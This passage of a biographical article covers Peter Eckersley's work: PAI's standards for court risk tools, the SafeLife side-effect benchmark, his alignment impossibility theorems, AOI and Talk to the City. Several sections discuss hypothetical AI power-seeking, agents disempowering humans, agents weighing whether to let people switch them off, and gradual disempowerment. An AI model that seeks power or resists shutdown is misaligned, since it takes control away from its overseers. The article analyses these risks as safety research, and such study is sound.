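A person in Group 1 who would not have reoffended is three times as likely to get the damaging label. Equalising those error rates would make the labels mean different things in the two groups. PAI did not say which idea of fairness should take priority. It suggested applying several corrections and treating the spread of results as part of the prediction's uncertainty. In his theorem paper, Eckersley had already taken a similar approach to ethics in general.

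PAI set ten minimum requirements for courts and toolmakers:

1. Train the tool on data that measure what it is meant to predict.
2. Measure and reduce bias in the statistical model.
3. Predict different outcomes separately.
4. Make the predictions, and the reasons for them, easy to interpret.
5. Report how uncertain each prediction is.
6. Train the people who use the tool.
7. Make sure it reflects public policy goals, including in the thresholds for "high" and "low" risk.
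8. Open its design and training data to outside scrutiny.
9. Keep records that let defendants check and challenge their scores.
10. Monitor and audit the tool after it comes into use.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) did not believe that any existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten requirements. In its 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*, PAI advised policymakers to meet the requirements or stop using the tools for decisions to incarcerate. Nearly all the experts it consulted agreed that the tools were not ready to help detain anyone without an individual hearing. They disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify such detention, since using a score means judging a person partly by what similar people did.

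Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had helped to introduce risk assessment tools, accepted PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It still defended validated tools because it considered the existing bail system deeply unfair. PAI's study does not establish whether flawed tools are worse than judges working without them, partly because courts had collected too little data. PAI preferred to compare the tools with other possible reforms.

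### SafeLife

PAI's court study dealt with systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Eckersley's main technical project at PAI dealt with the damage systems do to things their objectives leave out. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If its reward depends only on how fast it carries boxes across a room, it gets no reward for avoiding a vase in its path. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything worth protecting.

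*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game that tests for this. The program, or agent, moves around a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and the rest stay as they are. The agent can add or remove cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. Fragile green patterns worth no points lie in between, and the test is whether the agent destroys them.

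Because patterns also change on their own, comparing the board before and after would include changes the agent didn't cause. SafeLife runs each level twice, once with the agent and once without it. After the agent finishes, both versions run for another 1,000 steps, and the program records how often each square holds a green cell. The side-effect score, which is zero for a perfectly safe agent, is the "earth mover's distance" between the two records, or the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Shifting a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, shifting it by five adds about 0.76, and destroying it adds 1.

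Wainwright and Eckersley allowed this score only for testing. An agent trained on it might learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

Their first agents became good at the game within two million steps, but not safe. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped moving aimlessly, then stayed roughly level while performance kept improving. The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On still boards, this reduced the damage somewhat but lowered the agents' scores, and large penalties made them do almost nothing. The penalty backfired on boards with "spawners", which create new cells at random, because agents would destroy a spawner to stop it from changing the board.

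Other researchers soon used the SafeLife benchmark. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied a method that rewards an agent for keeping its ability to pursue a different, randomly chosen goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) tested another method. SafeLife levels have many possible side effects that unfold over time, whereas earlier test worlds had one per level. However, its scoring requires a copy of the world in which the agent never acted and an agreed list of what counts as damage, which are readily available only in simulation.

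### Two theorems about uncertainty

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018), Eckersley argued that a system that decides between people's lives cannot ignore everything outside its objective, and he doubted that anyone could write an objective good enough for the job. The paper grew out of the NIPS poster, and he credited Aaron Swartz with inspiring it. He posted it on 31 December 2018, and his homepage also lists it as a paper at the 2019 SafeAI workshop. The subtitle is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system as versatile as a person. But he also had more immediate cases in mind, such as medical software, autonomous weapons and even rigid bureaucracies.

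An impossibility theorem proves that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy every one of a list of plausible conditions. Several come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit discovered the best-known conflict of this kind. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which any welfare above zero means a life worth living:

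| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| B | 1,001 million people at 2 | 2,002 million |
| C | 1 million people at 101 and 1,000 million at 1 | 1,101 million |

Many people would say that world A is better than world B, because a million flourishing lives are better than a billion that are barely worth living. B seems better than C, because it has the same number of people but more welfare, shared equally. And C seems better than A, because the original million are slightly better off and everyone added has a life worth living. These judgements form a cycle, so any complete ranking of the three worlds must contradict at least one of them.

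Eckersley asked how much certainty a system would have to give up to avoid this. One option is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared. Leaving only one pair open does not help, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, which contradicts the judgement that C beats A. The system has to leave at least two of the judgements undecided. For example, it could rank A above B and leave C uncompared with either. The same reasoning works for a circle of any length.

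The other option is to keep complete rankings but spread probability over several of them. Suppose the system gives a one-third chance to each of these, with the best world first:

| Ranking | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |

Each judgement then holds with probability 2/3. No other mixture can raise all three above 2/3, because every ranking breaks at least one judgement. The probabilities of breaking them must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. In a circle of *n* judgements, at least one fails with probability 1/*n* or more.

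These proofs are short and sound, but the uncertainty they guarantee shrinks as the circle grows, so a system could be 99% sure of every judgement in a circle of 100. The system must also still choose between worlds. If it picks the likelier winner of each pair in the table, its preferences form the same circle again, as voters' can in Condorcet's paradox. If it gives each world an average score across the rankings, it is using a utility function again. Uncertainty changes what the system does only if it also has a rule for what to do when unsure, such as asking a person.

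Eckersley argued that value learning does not remove the conflict. He was answering the objection that designers need not write an objective because a system could learn people's values by watching what they do. If people's judgements form a circle, a system that forces them into one complete ranking must still violate at least one of them, even if it learned the ranking. Learning can help only if the system can also represent the uncertainty.

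Another reply is to accept one unwelcome conclusion. Some philosophers think that B is better than A, and their view is consistent. Eckersley objected that ethicists have not agreed on which condition to give up, so a designer who chose one would be building a disputed answer into a system with power over other people's lives. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on moral disagreement, and the theorems give someone who is confident that B is better no reason to change their mind.

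### The conjectures about power

Eckersley ended with two unproven conjectures about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would find some of the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and stopping others from interfering. He thought most worries about aligning future AGI came from this risk. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) quotes him on that point in a footnote but does not draw on the theorems. LaCroix reaches a related conclusion through a different argument: the more people a system has to serve, the fewer preferences they all share, so alignment becomes a question of governance.

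Eckersley suspected that certainty about their objectives made powerful agents dangerous. An agent that wants one precise thing, without limit, can expect almost anyone else to get in its way eventually. He conjectured that such agents would nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives would do so only if the others threatened a wide range of the agents' possible objectives.

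The obvious objection is that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that does not know whether it should cure malaria or build railways can use money and computers for both, and may seek them even more while it is uncertain. The exception in the companion conjecture is also very broad. People who can switch an agent off threaten every goal it might have, so they could fall under the exception when their control matters most.

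Uncertainty looks more promising when it is about what people want and the agent expects to learn from them. In the "off-switch game", a robot can act at once, do nothing or let a person decide whether to stop it. Suppose its plan is worth 10 to the person if it helps and −10 if it harms, stopping it is worth 0, and the person makes the wrong call one time in ten:

| Robot's confidence that the plan helps | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of letting the person decide |
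|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

With these numbers, the robot does better to defer unless it is more than 90% confident. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a more general version in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A robot that helps an imperfect human must model its own uncertainty to remain under supervision, but even then it may do better to act alone. Their result supports Eckersley's belief that certainty is dangerous, but not his hope that uncertainty would usually be enough.

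Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, though they do not cite Eckersley. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, with no way to say that the answers cannot be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and a system learning from those choices may then model the person as irrational. For shutdown, however, Benavoli and colleagues propose a much firmer rule than uncertainty. Their robot puts an instruction to shut down ahead of every other goal, so no amount of success at its task could make up for disobeying.

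## The AI Objectives Institute: its idea, its critics and its work after his death

Around the time he left PAI in 2020, Eckersley convened the stop-covid.tech group, which worked on privacy-preserving contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone infected, but collecting everyone's location would have given governments a record of where people sleep, worship and meet. In the usual privacy-preserving design, phones broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive. Someone who tests positive can publish the codes their phone sent, and other phones check that list against the codes they stored, so no central computer has to record who met whom.

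He was also a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI, then co-founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) in 2021 and became its chief scientist. He called himself "a co-founder" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, but AOI later credited him alone as its founder. Brittney Gallagher has also served in its leadership.

EFF's obituary describes AOI as a collaboration between technology companies, civil society and academia. That description fits PAI, whose members are organisations of those kinds, much better than AOI. AOI describes itself as a non-profit research and development lab that also hosts other people's projects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), a grant notice, mentions researchers from leading AI laboratories, but as volunteers who work alongside product builders, psychologists, economists and political theorists. EFF may have confused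 his last two employers.

### Markets with something missing

A market steers labour and materials towards whatever people will pay for, without anyone planning the result, so in a loose sense it optimises for something. But if a paint factory's waste poisons a river, the price of paint doesn't reflect the harm to people downstream, and the factory's owners have no financial reason to prevent it. Eckersley described harms like this as missing components of the objective function that markets optimise. A tax on the waste would add the missing component.

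It is easy to put it back badly. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Suppose the factory releases 100 kg of poison a day in a million litres of water, and a regulator limits the concentration at the pipe to 25 milligrams per litre. The factory can comply in two ways:

| What the factory does | Concentration at the pipe | Poison reaching the river |
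|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 mg per litre | 100 kg |
| Filters out three-quarters of the poison | 25 mg per litre | 25 kg |
| Adds three million litres of clean water | 25 mg per litre | 100 kg |

If water is cheaper than filters, the factory will probably add water. The regulator's figures will then improve by 75% while the river receives as much poison as before.

Designers of AI systems face the same problem. A system designed to increase the minutes people spend watching a video site may end up recommending whatever keeps them from going to bed. Eckersley thought that failed interventions in markets and failures of AI safety were "deeply analogous". The interventions he had in mind included taxes, subsidies and regulation, as well as private ones such as product labels and the environmental and social targets that some investors set for companies.

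He also used the idea to explain part of the disagreement between left and right over economic policy. When something goes wrong, one person first guesses that a market failed to account for a cost, and another that a bureaucracy interfered and made things worse. Eckersley suggested that these people start with different estimates of how often each kind of failure happens. He thought both very likely occur at some rate, and he wanted AOI to reduce both.

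Others were also comparing AI with institutions. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that many fears about machine intelligence are really about how it amplifies the power of bureaucracies and markets. It describes all three as parts of one ecosystem, which exchange data, change together and pose similar control problems. Eckersley's 2018 theorem paper had also listed rigid bureaucracies among the systems that should not be too certain of their objectives.

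### The argument on LessWrong

AOI's first large grant drew its first prominent critic. In the second half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked six people to recommend how three donors should spend about $9.6 million. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $485,000 for AOI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The money was for general support and went through another charity, the Foresight Institute.

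One of the six, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, published a long account of the process in December 2021 and singled out AOI as the only funded organisation he considered actively harmful. He could not have stopped the grant. The original rules would have let him keep AOI off the public list, but the six had unanimously given up that power because they did not want their silence about a grant to look like approval. The process also favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about, so AOI could win support over his objection.

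Mowshowitz believed that AOI meant to bring AI under "democratic control" and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He strongly opposed what he took the agenda to be, but he also thought nobody should use AI in this way, whatever their politics. He borrowed the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of monkeys fighting over who gets a poisoned banana first to argue that if advanced AI is likely to be disastrous for everyone, a contest over who controls it is a distraction. He accepted, though, that AOI was doing some worthwhile research on making AI do what people want. Some other recommenders had a milder worry, that the field of AI safety would come to look partisan.

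He offered little evidence for the charge and did not link to AOI's website because he avoided sending readers to things he considered harmful. One reader found the phrase "through democratic consultation" on an AOI page. That phrase supports the "democratic" part of the description but not the claim that AOI wanted to force its politics on anyone.

Eckersley joined the discussion in a friendly tone. He thought AOI had probably explained itself badly, said it was trying hard not to have a political agenda of its own, and offered to talk to find the source of any disagreement. Mowshowitz was willing to have a call but expected to find disagreements beyond politics. He replied that if AOI had no agenda, its public statements were highly misleading.

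Another commenter thought the wording was part of the problem, because some readers who see "capitalism is suboptimal" suspect that the writer privately favours communism and has toned it down for a wider audience. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* had made a similar complaint about existing institutions without causing alarm, perhaps because it used the language of academic economics.

Eckersley conceded that AOI's first communications had "probably over-emphasized" the missing parts of market objectives and said too little about how attempts to add them can backfire. He denied that the idea implied dismantling markets or capitalism. AOI would try not to take sides on which goals society should pursue, though it might take positions on how society should choose them.

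That was a fair answer to the charge that AOI was hostile to markets, but it did not make the project politically neutral. Somebody has to decide which costs count as missing, and calling a cost "missing" already implies that it should be included. Most people would include a poisoned river, but they disagree about a closed high street or a widening gap in incomes. The method of choosing is also political, because a referendum, an expert panel and a market in pollution permits would give influence to different people.

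A commenter objected to the comparison itself, writing that a market has no source code in which anyone could set or change an objective function. In the commenter's view, a market is a group of people who pursue their own interests through voluntary trades, and bad outcomes arise because people acting separately often cannot reach an arrangement that would leave some of them better off and nobody worse off.

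In the paint factory's case, both descriptions lead to much the same remedy. The people downstream might be willing to pay the factory to stop polluting, but there are thousands of them and each would rather let the others pay. A tax gives the factory a reason to pollute less, and the market then behaves as if the river were part of its objective. The difference between the descriptions matters more when a new price is not the natural solution. If fishermen are emptying a lake because each expects the others to take whatever he leaves, they may need an agreement and a way to enforce it. Someone who looks only for a missing term in an objective could overlook this solution.

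The same commenter also asked how AOI's approach compared with the large economic literature on market failure and government failure, which was perhaps the harder question. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote about taxing harm to third parties a century before AOI existed, and economists have long studied how regulations go wrong. AOI could have answered that AI research lets people watch an optimiser exploit a bad target thousands of times under controlled conditions, which no government can do with an economy. It would still have needed to show that this leads to policies economists would have missed. Eckersley commented twice in the thread but answered neither this question nor the objection about source code.

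In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether AOI's approach would help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A sceptical commenter replied that economic reformers have to treat people as black boxes, because nobody can look inside them and see exactly what they will do. With an AI system, researchers can try to work out from its internal numbers, or weights, what algorithm it is running. They can also put copies of the system in identical situations, for example to check whether it uses a concept consistently, whereas a person would remember the previous test. The commenter therefore asked why alignment researchers should limit themselves to methods that would also work on an economy.

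The sceptic thought it might be easier to apply lessons from alignment to economics than the reverse, but claimed to know much less about that. The doubt seems to be a strong objection to any plan to solve alignment mainly by copying market regulation. It is a weaker objection to AOI's wider purpose, because companies and governments will use AI systems, and even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can serve an owner with bad incentives.

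### After 2022

Eckersley died on 2 September 2022. His family confirmed that he was 44, although many notices say 43.

Eckersley left AOI a way of thinking about the problem, but most of the work it is now known for came after his death. In February 2023 it published a white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. Deger Turan represented the institute in discussions with Taiwan's government, and Colleen McKenzie has served as executive director.

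In a post after Eckersley's death, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) set out a strategy based on "differential technological development". This means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones or at least keep up with them. AOI liked the strategy because it does not require accurate forecasts and can still help if people adopt it late. The institute ruled out research on making AI models more powerful. It also had no plans for technical alignment research, except on how AI fits into social systems.

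One of its projects was a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design it worked on with the researcher known as Davidad. An institution would divide a problem among smaller components, each with a limited job that someone had verified, instead of giving the whole problem to one large AI system. Some components could be people. Human overseers would check the work passed between components, which should limit the damage a faulty component can do and make it easier to replace. AOI hoped to show that such a system could match or beat a single large model on restricted tasks.

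Another AOI project modelled the arrival of new technology as a game with many rounds. In each round, a civilisation uses some of its capabilities, which strengthens or weakens its ability to make good decisions in the next. For example, a society that lets convincing false text flood its news may have more trouble judging the next invention. AOI wanted to use the model to identify which features of the world most need protecting. One candidate was people's justified confidence that what machines tell them is usually true.

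The post says that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize" to social ones, or the reverse, which is a more cautious form of Eckersley's founding idea. AOI has also run a project called Markets as Learning Optimizers, which compares optimisation in AI with optimisation in social systems. Because it makes this comparison, the project comes closest to the question he left open on LessWrong.

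### Talk to the City

AOI's best-known project deals with the more practical problem of finding out what people want, which an institution has to know before it can pursue it. Answers to a fixed-choice survey are easy to count, but they include only the opinions its author thought of. Open questions let people explain their views, but someone then has to read thousands of replies.

Talk to the City, which the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Talk to the City* (2023) dates to 2023, uses large language models to do much of that reading. These are the AI systems behind chatbots. Anyone can inspect and reuse the code. An early version worked on material such as tweets and results from Polis, a program for online consultations. *Talk to the City*, a set of notes on the tool, says that this version grouped comments with a technique called BERTopic. For a city that has asked residents about its buses,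 the method goes roughly like this:

1. A language model turns each comment into a long list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. "The 14 never comes on time" ends up close to "I waited forty minutes again".
2. A program called UMAP shortens the lists while trying to keep similar comments together. This also makes it possible to draw them as points on a map.
3. Another program, HDBSCAN, looks for places where the points are crowded and treats each crowd as a cluster. Nobody has to decide in advance how many there should be.
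4. The tool presents the clusters as a map of opinion, on which an official might find separate groups about lateness, fares and safety at night.

In AOI's early plans, the tool would also give each cluster its own chatbot, so that a policymaker could question "the people worried about fares" and get an impression of what a citizens' assembly might say. Such a chatbot could easily invent an opinion that nobody in the group had expressed. AOI acknowledged that language models were not reliable enough for some purposes and proposed to begin with small experiments. In conversation with Taiwan's digital ministry, Turan treated chat as a temporary solution, "just what we know so far", and expected that better ways of using language models would follow.

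HDBSCAN, which groups the points, leaves out any that belong to no cluster, so a comment about a broken ramp might not appear on the map if only one wheelchair user mentioned it. A cluster's size shows how many people in the sample raised a subject, which may differ a good deal from how many residents care about it. The tool can help officials find arguments they had not considered, but it cannot replace a representative poll.

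AOI used a different method in a later project in Michigan, where it worked with the nonprofit Silent Cry to analyse video interviews with former prisoners about returning to ordinary life. According to a summary of the case study, *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, the language model GPT-4 Turbo identified topics and subtopics, and the system extracted people's main claims and stories. The team had to make sure that claims went under the right headings and did not appear twice.

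Interviewees described trouble with digital skills, finding work and discrimination in housing. These problems would be familiar to people who work with former prisoners, and the summary reports no change in policy. The benefit was that officials could hear about the problems in the words of people who had experienced them. Judging the tool would require comparing its report with one by a careful human reader of the same interviews, to see what each left out.

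Taiwan's interest was the most promising sign that governments might use it. In a meeting recorded by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Jia-Wei Cui said that the ministry, Taiwan's AI Academy and the long-running public consultation project vTaiwan all wanted to use the tools. Turan wanted AOI's next steps to fit what the ministry would use. In the ministry's other transcript, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, he argued that better democratic input had to go beyond tweet-length comments, and that summarisation was central to this.

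In discussions with Taiwanese colleagues, an AOI speaker also said that the tool could summarise a large conversation, but that AOI had not yet built a way to return the summary to participants and record how their views developed. Without that, people can tell a government what they think but cannot easily reconsider after hearing each other.

AOI has listed other uses, including work on decisions within a trade union, on the needs of people in refugee camps, and on AI forecasts with the prediction platform Metaculus. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a recommendation for a $500,000 grant for Talk to the City and another AOI project, Moral Mirror.

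### The institute in 2026

Turan also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply these things instead, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if nobody intends that. The paper came from researchers at several institutions and is not an AOI project, but its subject is close to Eckersley's concern with large systems that drift away from human interests because of what their incentives leave out.

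AOI received its own nonprofit status in 2024. Its later projects include the AI Supply Chain Observatory, which looks for early warnings of supply chain disruption, and simulations of how people and institutions might respond to much more capable AI. AOI has also slightly changed how it describes itself. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Objectives Institute* reproduces a statement that AI and future economic systems should serve human objectives, "enabled by broad public input and scalable cooperation". A version on a donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, adds "free markets" to that list. AOI may have added the phrase to answer critics like Mowshowitz, or just to make explicit what Eckersley had told them in the thread.

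The institute was still active in early 2026 but published infrequently. Reletter's index page *AOI’s Newsletter* records 14 issues, the latest from February 2026 and the previous one from June 2025.
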